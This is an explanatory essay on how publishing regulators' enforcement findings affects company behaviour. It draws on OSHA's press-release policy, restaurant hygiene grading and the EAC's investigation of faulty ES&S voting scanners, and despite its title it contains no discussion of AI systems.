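# How Publishing Enforcement Findings Affects Regulated Companies, and What It Means for AI Models

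## What it means to publish an enforcement finding, and how that could change behaviour

A regulator that concludes a company has broken a rule can settle the matter privately, with a letter, a fine or an agreement to fix the problem, or it can publish its conclusion and name the company. People often call publication "naming and shaming", though van Erp (2012) notes in *Naming and Shaming in Regulatory Enforcement* that regulators generally prefer the milder word "disclosure".

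Supporters expect publishing a finding to push the named company, and others watching, to follow the law. Critics expect it to lead companies to hide problems and fight every ruling, and to ruin some that did nothing wrong. Lawyers, economists and criminologists have studied these effects since at least the early 1970s, mostly in fields such as workplace safety, pollution and finance. Authorities that police AI developers now face the choice of whether to publish, but they have little record of their own, so most of the evidence comes from the older fields.

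### What counts as an enforcement finding

An enforcement finding is a regulator's written conclusion about whether a company or product met a legal requirement, so the term includes findings that clear a company.

Several other kinds of announcement resemble an enforcement finding. A company's incident report gives its own account of what went wrong and usually contains no judgement about the law. A rating scheme, such as hygiene grades for restaurants, scores every firm; Johnson (2017), in *Regulation by Shaming*, separates such schemes from policies that publicise only the worst performers. A safety warning concerns a hazard, and officials may issue one before they know who caused it. An announcement that an investigation has begun contains no conclusion, but according to Cortez, in *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era*, share prices can fall sharply on news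 of a preliminary investigation that has not yet found any wrongdoing.

American lawyers call much of this "adverse agency publicity". The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, defined the term in *Adverse Agency Publicity* (1973) as statements that invite public attention to an agency's action and may harm the people named. The definition excludes merely letting the public see a record. The distinction matters because a publicly available finding may still have gone unread.

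### The choices in a publication rule

A publication rule is the law or policy that determines which findings a regulator publishes, when, and in how much detail. Under mandatory publication, the regulator must publish once set conditions are met; otherwise it publishes at its discretion. *Naming and Shaming in Financial Market Regulations* (Pfaeltzer, 2014) describes how the Netherlands wrote the publication of named sanctions into its Financial Supervision Act. When *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies* (Gellhorn, 1973) surveyed US agencies, most had no such statute. They relied on an implied power to inform the public, and few had written down when to use it. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) asked every agency to publish standards. Nearly forty years later, Cortez found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Trade Commission had done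 so but most others had not.

The rule must also specify whether to name the company and how much detail to publish. An anonymous summary can teach other firms what the law requires, but customers can't act on it without knowing which company it concerns. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's financial regulator until 2013, usually published only a summary of the facts and the sums the firm had to pay. Publishing the full reasoning lets outsiders check it, but also gives the company more to dispute.

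Regulators differ most in when they publish. A typical case at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) produces three or four announcements, covering the investigation, its conclusion, the penalty and the private lawsuits that follow. For most of the 2000s, the FSA made only one announcement per case, at the very end. Dutch financial supervisors fall in between. They publish a fine with the firm's name as soon as they impose it, before the firm has exhausted its appeals, as bijzonderstrafrecht.nl's *A new 'naming and shaming' regime for financial markets* explains. ACUS would allow agencies to publicise open cases only in limited circumstances, such as a significant risk to public health. It also wanted agencies to state prominently when allegations are provisional, give the company notice and time to prepare a reply, and issue any correction through the same channels as the original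 announcement.

Where a finding appears can matter as much as whether it appears. Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, required publicly held mine operators to report to the SEC certain enforcement actions by the mine safety regulator (Crowell & Moring, *Dodd-Frank Financial Reform Act Imposes New SEC Reporting Requirements*, 2010). The regulator already posted its safety records on its own website, but few investors had been reading them there, whereas investors do read company filings. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to report with mines whose owners did not. Citations fell by about 11 percent, injuries by 13 percent and productivity by 0.9 percent, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*.

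### A company's calculation

The simplest theory of enforcement treats a company as a calculator that obeys the law when obeying is cheaper. Such a company complies when

c < p(F + qR)

where c is the cost of complying, p the chance that the regulator catches a breach, F the fine, q the chance that the regulator publishes a breach it has caught, and R the reputational penalty, meaning whatever the company loses because customers, workers, investors or partners react.

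Suppose a company would have to spend 20 million to comply with a rule. If it breaks the rule, it has a 10 percent chance of being caught and fined 50 million, and it suffers a reputational penalty of 300 million if the regulator publishes the finding. If the regulator never publishes (q = 0), the expected loss from breaking the rule is 0.1 × 50 = 5 million, so the company breaks it. If the regulator always publishes (q = 1), the expected loss is 0.1 × (50 + 300) = 35 million, so the company complies. Without publication, the fine would have to exceed 200 million to make the company comply. The break-even value of q is one half, so a regulator with discretion over publication must convince this company that it publishes more than half of the breaches it catches.

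### How publication could improve conduct

Everything in that example depends on R, which varies a great deal. Gellhorn thought it varied with how strongly the public disapproves of the conduct, how much the firm needs a good name, how far the reaction spreads to the rest of its business, and how likely the public is to hear about it.

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) estimates the reputational loss companies suffer when enforcement findings are published. The FSA and the London Stock Exchange announced each case once, with the exact sum due, so any fall in a company's market value beyond that sum measures the reputational loss. Of 341 cases between 2001 and 2011, 83 involved listed companies, and 40 remained after excluding those where news had leaked or other events had affected the share price. Over three days, the shares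 fell by 1.68 percent more than market movements would predict, and reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines.

The fall in share price depended on whom the firm had harmed. In the 26 cases where the firm had wronged its own customers or investors, its shares fell 2.62 percent on average. In the other 14 the victims were outsiders, as when a bank failed to guard against money laundering, and the price did not move significantly. Buyers and investors punish a firm that might cheat them, but they don't seem to mind much if it harms strangers. For that kind of harm, R is close to zero, so publication leaves the expected loss in the example at 5 million and deterrence has to come from the fine. In a VoxEU column, the same researchers therefore argue for much larger penalties when the victims do not trade with the firm.

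Workers can react too. Johnson cites an experiment in which workers who learned about the hazards of their jobs wanted higher pay and became more likely to quit.

Publication may also change other companies' estimate of p. The effect on the company in breach is called specific deterrence, and the effect on others who see what happened to it is called general deterrence. US workplace safety inspectors visited fewer than 1 percent of the 8 million workplaces they cover in 2016, and many managers may never have thought about them, so their estimates have room to change. But other companies have to hear the news first. In *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) picked eight penalties that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had announced in 2000 and telephoned 233 facilities in the same industries. Only 42 percent of respondents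 recognised the case from their own industry when the interviewer described it, but 89 percent knew of some enforcement action against another firm, and 63 percent reported having acted on such news.

Fear explains less of this than the inequality implies. Most of these firms already complied for other reasons, and Thornton and colleagues concluded that news of penalties mainly reminded them to check their routines and reassured them that rivals who cheat get caught. The study's figures come from interviews with managers, and managers who already care about compliance may simply remember more cases.

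Some companies break rules because they do not know them. A published finding that describes the breach in detail shows every reader how the regulator interprets the law. According to van Erp (2010), in *Regulatory disclosure of offending companies in the Dutch financial market*, publication in Dutch finance came to be used mainly to inform companies about enforcement policy, and probably did little to keep consumers away from risky products.

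Publishing findings also exposes the regulator to scrutiny. In 1971 the FDA recalled every product of Bon Vivant, a small soup maker, after a man died of botulism. Investigators found the toxin in five cans, all from one batch. Weeks after the recall, Campbell found the same toxin in its own soup, and the FDA let it recall only the suspect lots. Critics charged that the agency had made an example of a family firm. Because both cases were public, the FDA's commissioner had to explain the difference, and said that Bon Vivant's equipment was faulty and its records were useless for tracing bad cans. By then Bon Vivant had filed for bankruptcy.

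### How publication could backfire

The more a written finding can hurt a company, the more the company gains by leaving regulators nothing to find. The clearest evidence comes from cybersecurity, where companies fear lawsuits after a data breach. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) attributes lawyers' dominant role in breach response partly to their supposed ability to keep what investigators learn confidential. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* reproduces one law firm's advice to consider having no investigative reports at all. According to FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, lawyers told Wolff that they never let forensic firms write down recommendations. These companies were trying to keep information from plaintiffs, but regulators' inspectors read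 the same files.

Suppose staff at the company in the example react to mandatory publication by no longer writing problems down, and p halves to 5 percent. The expected loss drops from 35 million to 0.05 × 350 million = 17.5 million, which is less than the 20 million cost of complying, so the company goes back to breaking the rule. Breaking the rule becomes the less expensive option once p falls below about 5.7 percent. The company's engineers also lose the records they would need to fix the problems.

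Gaming is similar to concealment. The company changes what gets measured, reported or published but does not change its conduct. For example, if regulators must publish every penalty above a known amount, companies will bargain for a penalty just below it.

Publication also gives companies more reason to contest a finding. If a company has a 20 percent chance of overturning a finding before it comes out, an appeal is worth 10 million when only the fine is at stake and 70 million when the reputational penalty is too. Dutch evidence suggests that such disputes can draw attention away from the offence. *Naming without shaming* (van Erp, 2011) found that naming offenders deterred other financial intermediaries to some extent, but that the intermediaries felt stigmatised and became defiant. In the capital market, publication made offences look less serious and the regulator look powerless. *Messy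 Business* (van Erp, 2013) found that the press covered sanctions on banks and capital market firms as a power struggle between company and regulator. Companies in the United States have also challenged publicity in court, mostly without success, because judges rarely treat it as a final decision they can review.

Publicity can also harm companies that did nothing wrong. In 1971 the EPA announced that it had asked the Justice Department to act against 35 polluters, and its general counsel suggested that criminal suits would follow in many or all cases. The department brought no proceedings in 30 of them. Food warnings, which are not enforcement findings, have done greater damage. In 1959 a US cabinet secretary urged the public to avoid cranberries from two states because of a weed killer. Almost the whole national crop went unsold at Thanksgiving, and inspectors later cleared 99 percent of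 it. In 2011 Hamburg officials wrongly blamed Spanish cucumbers for a deadly E. coli outbreak. Growers lost perhaps 200 million dollars a week, and a German court later held that one of them should receive compensation, as Food Safety News' *German Court* (2015) reported. A regulator that has gathered evidence and heard the company's reply should err less often, but its errors do the same kind of harm.

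Wrongful findings also weaken deterrence. Let e be the chance that a regulator wrongly condemns a company that complied. Since complying no longer rules out a penalty, the condition becomes c < (p − e)(F + qR). With p at 10 percent and e at 5 percent, the right-hand side is 17.5 million, the same as if staff had hidden half the breaches.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Regulators publish their worst cases, and a company in its worst year will often do better the next year whether or not anyone names it. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore overstates the effect of publication. Researchers also cannot easily tell which other companies heard the news and might have reacted.

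Violations appear in the data only where someone looks, and publicity can change where inspectors look. Johnson works through this problem formally in the study's *Online Appendix*. If an industry has 1,000 violations and inspectors find a tenth of them, the record shows 100. If a publicity campaign then cuts the true number to 700 but also brings in complaints, so that inspectors find a fifth, the record shows 140 and the campaign looks like a failure. If staff had instead stopped reporting hazards, the record would have improved while the danger stayed the same. Good studies find a way around this, as Johnson did by comparing the effects of safety cases with penalties just above and just below the threshold for a press release.

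Many of the best studies, including Johnson's, examine findings that an agency published under its own policy, without a statutory duty. The workplace safety agency set its press release rule internally and did not announce it, so companies had no text to plan around. A statute would tell them in advance that q is close to one, which should strengthen deterrence but would also give their lawyers time to prepare. The mine safety study does involve a duty that Congress imposed, but the companies published the findings themselves, in filings for investors.

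## Workplace safety press releases and restaurant grades

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects US workplaces, began issuing a press release whenever the penalties in a case reached a fixed sum. Companies did not know about the rule, so Johnson (*American Economic Review*, 2020) could measure how a published finding changes the conduct of other firms nearby. By contrast, every restaurant owner and inspector knows which hygiene score earns an A, and researchers still disagree about whether the grades made customers any safer.

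### OSHA's press release rule

OSHA's regional offices have sent press releases to local newspapers and trade magazines since at least the early 2000s. In January 2009, for example, inspectors visited a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, and in April OSHA fined it $73,275. In its press release, OSHA listed the hazards, such as missing guardrails, and implied that the plant had not made safety part of its culture. The *Gainesville Times* ran the story the same day.

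Until May 2009, each OSHA region had its own policy on which penalties to publicise. New England and the Southeast publicised those of 40,000 dollars or more, the Midwest started at 100,000, and some regions publicised almost none. Headquarters then set the cutoff at 40,000 dollars for most regions and 45,000 for three. OSHA officials told Johnson they weren't sure why those three differed. The average penalty was about 4,600 dollars and only about 1 percent of inspections reached the cutoff, so the releases covered the worst cases. David Michaels, who ran OSHA from 2009 to 2017, called the policy "regulation by shaming".

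### How a cutoff can stand in for an experiment

Because OSHA named the worst factories, Johnson could not simply compare them with the rest, and instead used a method called regression discontinuity. Two factories with penalties of $39,000 and $41,000 are probably about equally dangerous, since a slightly stricter inspector could account for the difference. But OSHA's rule called for a press release about only the second. If workplaces near the second factory later behave better than workplaces near the first, the release is the likely reason.

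Larger penalties might also influence the neighbours directly, so the method has to separate the effect of the release from the effect of the money. Johnson estimated

Y = α + γD + f(P − c) + ε

where Y is the number of violations that inspectors later found at a neighbouring workplace, P the penalty at the first factory and c the cutoff. D equals 1 if P is at or above c and 0 otherwise. The function f is a straight line with its own slope on each side of the cutoff, and it absorbs any gradual effect of the size of the penalty. α is a constant and ε covers everything else. What remains is γ, the sudden jump at the cutoff. "Neighbouring" meant in the same sector and, in the main analysis, within 5 kilometres, because managers there were the likeliest to read about the case in a local paper or a trade magazine.

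OSHA followed its own rule loosely. Staff publicised some smaller cases that involved an unusual hazard and skipped some larger ones because the inspector sent the paperwork too late. According to Johnson's appendix, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a release by 24 percentage points in the sample behind the main estimate. For about three quarters of the cases, the side of the cutoff made no difference to whether OSHA issued a release, so γ understates the effect of a release. Dividing γ by 0.24 gives that effect.

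The method fails if companies can control which side of the cutoff they fall on, because those that negotiated a penalty down to 39,999 dollars would probably differ from the rest, for example by having better lawyers. Inspectors could also have raised the penalties of companies they disliked to put them over the cutoff. OSHA officials told Johnson that inspectors calculate penalties by a set method and that the cutoff plays no part in it. Johnson also sorted penalties into 2,500-dollar bands and found no clustering on either side of the cutoff. Workplaces just above and just below it had similar records of earlier inspections and violations. When Johnson repeated the analysis with invented cutoffs, the effect disappeared.

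The most convincing check uses the years before 2009, when New England and the Southeast already had a 40,000-dollar cutoff for press releases and the other regions did not. In those two regions, inspectors found 0.34 fewer violations at workplaces near a factory fined just over 40,000 dollars than near one fined just under. In the other regions the difference was close to zero. Passing 40,000 dollars therefore reduced violations at nearby workplaces only when a press release came with the penalty.

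### What neighbouring workplaces did

Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection near factories just above the cutoff. Dividing by 0.24, the increase in the probability of a press release at the cutoff, gives 1.68 fewer violations per inspection for each press release. Inspectors found an average of 2.3 violations without a press release, so a release cut violations by 73 percent. The table shows how the effect weakened as Johnson included workplaces farther from the named factory.

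| Distance from the named factory | Fall in violations at the cutoff | Rise in the chance of a release | Fall in violations per release | Usual number of violations | Percentage fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 0.40 | 0.24 | 1.68 | 2.3 | 73 |
| Within 10 km | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 2.3 | 36 |
| Within 25 km | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 2.2 | 37 |
| Within 50 km | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 2.2 | 30 |

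The study's headline figure of 73 percent is imprecise. The standard error is 0.64 violations, so the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.9 violations, or from about a fifth of the usual number to more than all of it. The 30 percent figure rests on about 390,000 observations instead of fewer than 10,000, and its plausible range is narrower, from about 8 to 52 percent.

Violations were as far down in the third year after a case as in the first six months. The improvement didn't spread to other industries at any distance. Publicity might have changed which workplaces inspectors visited, so Johnson also looked only at inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. In the 2017 draft, the drop at the cutoff was 0.65 violations for planned inspections and 0.63 for all inspections.

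The evidence on injuries is weaker. OSHA opens a special inspection after a death or an accident that puts three or more workers in hospital, and the draft uses these inspections to count serious accidents. Over three years, there were 0.13 fewer of them near factories just above the cutoff than near those just below it, a 47 percent difference. But the cutoff decided whether OSHA issued a release in only about a fifth of cases. It is plausible that releases reduce accidents, but the effect can't be this large, because if releases caused the whole difference, each one prevented about 0.65 accidents in places that would otherwise have had 0.28.

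The estimate for the named company has the same problem. At later inspections, companies just above the cutoff averaged 1.40 fewer violations than companies just below it, which averaged 2.54. That would imply about seven fewer violations for each release. When Johnson left out inspections that followed a complaint, referral or accident, the difference shrank to 0.64 and could easily have been due to chance. The study is good evidence that publication deters other companies, but only weak evidence that it reforms the company named.

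Managers who read about a local case were also learning for the first time that OSHA publicized such cases. Under a published rule they would already know this, so any single release would probably add less.

### From 40 inspections to 210

The 2017 draft concluded that OSHA would need at least 40 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The published article puts the number at 210, but the increase does not come from a stronger effect.

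In the draft, Johnson counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres, where OSHA carried out about 20 inspections for each case. Earlier research had found that an inspection cuts later violations at the same workplace by between 28 and 48 percent. A release cut them by 73 percent, which Johnson described as two to three times the effect of inspecting every workplace. At the lower multiple, one release would have the effect of about 40 inspections.

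For the published version, Johnson widened the circle to 50 kilometres. Johnson told the magazine *Safety+Health* that OSHA carries out about 311 inspections in that area in the three years after a release. Violations at those workplaces fell by 30 percent, and Johnson used 48 percent as the effect of an inspection. These rounded figures give 311 × 0.30 / 0.48 = 194, close to the published 210. The same formula gives about 30 inspections for the 5-kilometre circle, fewer than the figure in the draft. Nearly all of the increase comes from counting a larger area.

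The comparison favours the press release by counting its effect on neighbouring workplaces while assuming that an inspection affects only the workplace inspected. But it may also understate the release's effect, because most workplaces near a named factory were never inspected and any improvement there isn't counted. The figure of 210 is best read as a rough indication that one release has the effect of many inspections. Releases can increase the effect of inspections but can't replace them, because there is nothing to publicise until an inspection has led to a large penalty.

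### Why employers responded

A press release might raise p in the compliance inequality by leading other managers to expect an inspection, or raise qR by leading them to fear bad publicity of their own.

Johnson's results don't settle whether managers read press releases to find out what OSHA was looking for. If they did, they would mainly have fixed the kinds of violation that the release described. Those violations fell by 0.22 per inspection, and all other kinds also fell by 0.22. The described violations were less common to begin with, so they fell by 25 percent and the others by 15 percent, but the margins of error are too wide to tell the two percentages apart.

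A press release cut violations within 10 kilometres by 1.77, or 75 percent, where unions were common, but had no effect where they were rare. It also had no detectable effect in states with "right-to-work" laws, which let workers decline to pay union dues even when a union contract covers them. Violations fell by 1.69 in other states. Johnson concluded that employers improve because workers with bargaining power can use a press release to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Employers without a union also responded if unions were strong in the area, perhaps because they wanted to keep one out.

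Union strength, though, wasn't determined by anything like the cutoff. Right-to-work states tend to have other laws that favour employers, and one of those could explain the difference. Press coverage also mattered. The effect was about three times larger where the main newspaper served few postal districts, and a paper with a small area is more likely to write about a local factory.

Customers sometimes reacted to the publicity. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavourings maker one week after OSHA publicised the company's violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. Company lawyers told Michaels that their clients worried more about the press release than the fine.

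Workers can respond to a press release by calling OSHA. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, used freedom of information requests to obtain more than a million tips workers sent to OSHA and its state counterparts between 2003 and 2023. They studied 554 press releases about penalties no more than 30,000 dollars above the cutoff. For each one, they measured the change in the number of tips from the same industry and county, then subtracted the change in other counties of the same state where OSHA had fined a company in that industry at about the same time but had not publicised the fine. This removes seasonal swings and statewide trends.

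Worker tips to OSHA rose by about 15 percent after a press release, or 0.72 extra tips per release over six months, and then the effect disappeared. The increase was concentrated in states with high union membership, where workers have less reason to fear retaliation. It appeared only when news outlets covered the release, and mainly when the release mentioned OSHA's complaint programme. Workers also learned what counts as a violation: tips increased about the kind of hazard in the release but not about other hazards.

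Across all 554 releases, the extra tips led to 172 more inspections and 845 more recorded violations within six months. Heese and Leonelli estimate that 144 fewer injuries occurred over the following 18 months, about half the number expected at the earlier injury rate. A few hundred tips seem unlikely to explain the whole decline, and much of it may have come from employers who improved safety because they feared publicity. Recorded violations rose before injuries fell, so a simple count of violations is a misleading measure of safety.

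### What happened to the policy

OSHA dropped the rule in 2017, after the first Trump administration took office. It issued no press releases for about a month, and the first new one, on February 23, announced that it had renewed a safety partnership with an Ohio construction group, according to ENR's *OSHA's First Trump-Era Press Releases Omit Sting For Employers*. OSHA published 29 enforcement releases in the first half of 2017, 18 of them before the inauguration, compared with 263 in the first half of 2016, according to Pacific Standard's *There’s a Strategy That Helps Prevent Injuries at Work* (2017).

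Inspectors were still finding serious violations. EHS Daily Advisor's *OSHA Citations Continue, But Press Releases Remain Scarce Under New Administration* compared a handful of press releases over four months with about 200 citations carrying penalties above $40,000. Because the rule was only an internal instruction, officials could abandon it without a vote or a public explanation.

Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, doubted that the policy had achieved as much as the study found. He told *Safety+Health* that too many things affect safety to credit a fall in injuries to a press release. The study's cutoff design answers most of that objection, since those other factors should be similar on both sides of the cutoff. Foulke also expected any effect to be short-lived, but the three-year results suggest otherwise. A stronger objection is that a company with a hundred lesser violations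 and a total penalty of 5,000 dollars would never have appeared in a press release, even if it was more dangerous to work at than a company that did.

OSHA still publicises individual cases. Its *News Releases* for July 2025 include a settlement in which a Newark roofing contractor accepted a $155,000 penalty, and similar announcements continued in summer 2026. But OSHA now has fewer findings to publicise. It carried out 20 percent fewer inspections in 2025 and issued 42 percent fewer fines for severe violations, according to figures that six Democratic senators released and Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

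Penalties for small employers have also fallen. In July 2025 the Department of Labor extended a 70 percent discount, previously for businesses with ten or fewer employees, to somewhat larger ones. The discount cuts a $100,000 penalty to $30,000, which would have been below the old publication cutoff. If publication depends on the size of the penalty, a change in how the agency calculates penalties also changes what the public hears about, even when the hazard is the same.

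### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores then rose by about 5 percent and that a restaurant's revenue began to depend on its grade. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent relative to the rest of California. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall, so Jin and Leslie inferred that kitchens had become cleaner. The study became a standard example of effective disclosure.

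Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reanalysed the hospital data and added more. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California in the years just before the cards were introduced, and illness fell sharply across the region when it ended. The same statistical test that found a benefit in Los Angeles also found one in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Ho and colleagues also argued that the original analysis set up its comparison wrongly and left out the most common foodborne germ after salmonella. Finally, they pointed out that because a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, any study using a few years of these data can easily find an effect that isn't there, while a study designed to avoid that mistake would miss even a large effect.

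Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their original conclusion in a published reply. Admissions in Los Angeles fell compared with the rest of California, and fell clearly compared with the central and northern parts of the state. Jin and Leslie conceded that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have improved restaurants in nearby counties.

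That explanation is possible, but it would require the grade cards to have reduced illness nearly as much in counties that had not adopted them as in the county that had. By comparison, the estimated effect of OSHA's press releases fell by more than half between 5 and 50 kilometres. The outbreak is the simpler explanation. If it is right, the effect of the cards on illness remains unknown, because the improved tests are too weak to show that the cards had no effect.

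### When inspectors know the boundary

The rise in hygiene scores doesn't prove that kitchens got cleaner either, because inspectors know how each score will affect the owner. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* examined inspection records from cities that post grades. In San Diego, grades were so inflated that nearly every restaurant had an A, and customers learned almost nothing from the card.

New York began posting restaurant grades in July 2010. Its inspectors add up points for violations, and a restaurant gets an A with 13 points or fewer and a B starting at 14. After the grades went up in restaurant windows, scores clustered at or just below 13. An inspector who reaches 14 points has to give the owner a B and may have to defend it on the spot, but can avoid the argument by overlooking one small violation. Ho also found that New York's scores were very noisy and differed from one inspector to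 the next, so the difference between an A and a B may reflect the inspectors more than the kitchens.

OSHA's inspectors had room to do the same. Part of each penalty depends on the inspector's judgement of how likely a hazard is to cause a severe accident, so an inspector could have lowered a penalty from 41,000 dollars to 39,000. Neither Johnson's bands nor a similar check by Heese and Leonelli, whose data run to 2023, shows any sign of this. The most likely reason is that employers didn't know where the line was and so had no reason to ask for a few thousand dollars off. New York's inspectors also faced the temptation far more often, because every restaurant visit affects a grade, while the press release line affected about one inspection in a hundred.

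*Digitizing Disclosure* (2018) tested a policy that combines features of both, in partnership with Yelp and the city of San Francisco. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent. A warning shown only on the pages of the worst restaurants cut them by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive a second one. Their kitchens may have become cleaner, or inspectors may have scored them more leniently because they knew a low score would lead to a warning.

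In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Phillip Leslie warned of a related risk, that health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were wrong. Companies can game a grade this way without an inspector's help.

Ho recommended that cities publish the detailed inspection records as well as the letter grade in the window. Inspectors could still shade scores, but outsiders could use the records to detect this by counting how many scores fall just on the favourable side of a grade boundary, the same test Johnson ran on OSHA's penalties.

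## Voting machines and election regulators

Nearly all voting machine buyers are public officials, so a regulator can inform almost the whole market of a fault by publishing one document. In the United States that regulator is the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a small federal agency created by the Help America Vote Act of 2002. The EAC does not fine manufacturers, and its most severe penalty is withdrawing a machine's certification, so a finding's effect depends mostly on what election officials do after reading it.

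### How a voting system gets and loses its certificate

A manufacturer that wants a certificate registers with the EAC and hires an accredited laboratory, of which there were two in late 2022. The laboratory checks the machine and its source code against federal guidelines, and the EAC's executive director decides whether to certify the machine based on the laboratory's report. This takes six months to more than a year, according to the EAC Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's Testing and Certification Program* (2023). The manufacturer pays the laboratory directly because the EAC has no legal authority to collect money for the tests. The EAC publishes the test plan and the certificate.

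Federal certification is voluntary because the 2002 act bars the EAC from imposing almost any requirement on state or local governments. Each state decides whether its counties may buy uncertified machines. Twelve states require full federal certification, and others require only testing to federal standards or the basic features listed in the act. But a manufacturer that joins the certification programme has to follow its rules.

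When the EAC hears of a fault in a certified system, its staff first hold an informal inquiry to judge whether the claim is credible. If it is, they may open a formal investigation, which ends in a written report. If that report confirms a breach of the standard, the EAC sends the manufacturer a notice of non-compliance. The company can then present its case and repair the system before the EAC decides whether to decertify it.

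The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's (EAC) *Quality Monitoring Program* (2025) lists formal investigations of only three system versions, from two manufacturers. The EAC's certification team had five people in February 2023. The EAC Office of Inspector General noted that the agency has little control over a machine once it reaches a county. When someone complained that uncertified machines carried EAC stickers, the agency could do little more than ask the manufacturer or the local officials.

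Outsiders can request an investigation but can't force one. In January 2020 Free Speech For People, an advocacy group, asked the EAC to investigate Election Systems & Software (ES&S), a large voting machine maker. The group alleged that ES&S had implied its DS200 ballot scanner was certified with a modem, when the certificate covered only the version without one. The EAC's general counsel replied by letter seven months later (EAC, 2020), and the list shows no formal investigation of the complaint.

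### The scanners that froze in Cleveland

The same DS200 scanner had been the subject of the EAC's first formal investigation. In April 2010, election workers in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, which includes Cleveland, tested their scanners before a primary. Of the first 279 they tried, 28 shut down and locked up, including nine that had passed the same test earlier. The *Plain Dealer*, the local newspaper, reported the failures on April 14. The EAC investigated because of that article, according to its *Formal Investigation Report* (2011).

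By the end of testing, the county had recorded 89 freezes on about 1,200 machines. On election day, May 4, poll workers reported four shutdowns among more than 1,000 scanners. They restarted the machines, and the county counted the ballots in those precincts by hand to check that no votes were missing.

Four shutdowns is a good result by the federal reliability standard, which requires a machine to run for at least 163 hours on average between failures. At a steady failure rate, a machine that only just met the standard would have about a 9 percent chance (1 − e^(−15/163)) of failing during 15 hours of election operations. A county with 1,000 such machines should expect about 90 failures. However, the EAC based its finding on a different clause, which requires a system to carry out its functions only in the intended manner. A one-line announcement that the scanner was "non-compliant" would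 have given election officials very little information about how often it failed.

In June 2010 the EAC issued a public advisory with instructions for restarting a frozen scanner. Three days later ES&S sent the agency an analysis in which it attributed the freezes to poor memory management and a failed call to the software that draws the screen. The EAC's engineers could not verify this because the company had left out its raw data and the details of its tests. The EAC opened a formal investigation in March 2011, almost eleven months after the newspaper article.

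By then they were also looking at three other faults. The scanner's log omitted important events, including votes cast and the freezes themselves. If a voter fed in a long ballot at an angle, the scanner could misread the marks. In one laboratory test, it accepted a ballot without counting it. ES&S had told some customers about the angled ballots in a technical bulletin in October 2009. The EAC issued a public advisory on the problem 21 months later, in July 2011.

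The EAC also published a chart too soon. *Formal Investigation Anomaly Status* (2011), posted that May, marked all four faults as fixed in a newer version of the system, Unity 3.2.1.0. Three weeks later an EAC engineer watched Cuyahoga County install that version. A scanner failed to count a valid vote, and touchscreens stopped responding at random. ES&S traced the touchscreen problem to a diagnostic log that its engineers had added while investigating the freezes. The log had no size limit and grew until it blocked the part of the memory that held the screen's settings.

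In its final report, on December 20, 2011, the EAC confirmed the freezes, the incomplete logs and the misread ballots. It concluded that ES&S's proposed repair did not fix all of these faults and that they remained in machines then in use. It also recommended an inspection of the company's quality control, because the repairs kept creating new faults.

The EAC classed the uncounted ballot as unsubstantiated, which is the hardest part of the report to follow. A laboratory had traced the fault to the source code. After certain error messages, the scanner could mistake an ordinary ballot for one 28 inches long and fail to register it. The EAC based its conclusion on a field visit and on tests of the newer version, in which ES&S had changed the code. Readers can see this problem only because the EAC published its reasoning as well as its conclusion.

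Election officials did not turn against the company. Jane Platten, who ran Cuyahoga County's elections, told the *Plain Dealer* that the scanners had counted every election accurately and that the county had safeguards against the faults (WYSO, 2011). Officials who have spent millions on a system and certified results with it have reasons to defend it. In this way they differ from the cheated customers and investors who drove down share prices in the British study by Armour and colleagues.

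### What withdrawing the certificate achieved

The EAC sent ES&S a *Notice of Non-Compliance* (2012) on February 1, 2012. The company had to remove the causes of the three confirmed faults and provide the repair to every affected jurisdiction, or the EAC would have to decertify the system. EAC staff promised not to do so until ES&S had had a reasonable chance to correct the problems.

ES&S had applied twelve days earlier to test another revision of the system, Unity 3.2.0.0 Rev. 3. The EAC certified it on May 16, according to the EAC's *ENewsletter Oct 2012* (2012). On August 3 ES&S asked to withdraw the original system's certification, and in September it also withdrew Rev. 1. The EAC's *Status of Systems Submitted for Certification* (2012) lists both as withdrawn by the manufacturer. They were still the only entries in the EAC's *Withdrawn Or Decertified Systems* (2024), so the EAC had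 not decertified any system by then.

By withdrawing the system, ES&S avoided an official decision to decertify it. That decision would have been the first of its kind in the programme's history, and competitors could have quoted it in every later sale. The system still lost its certificate, and the published finding had already been online for more than seven months.

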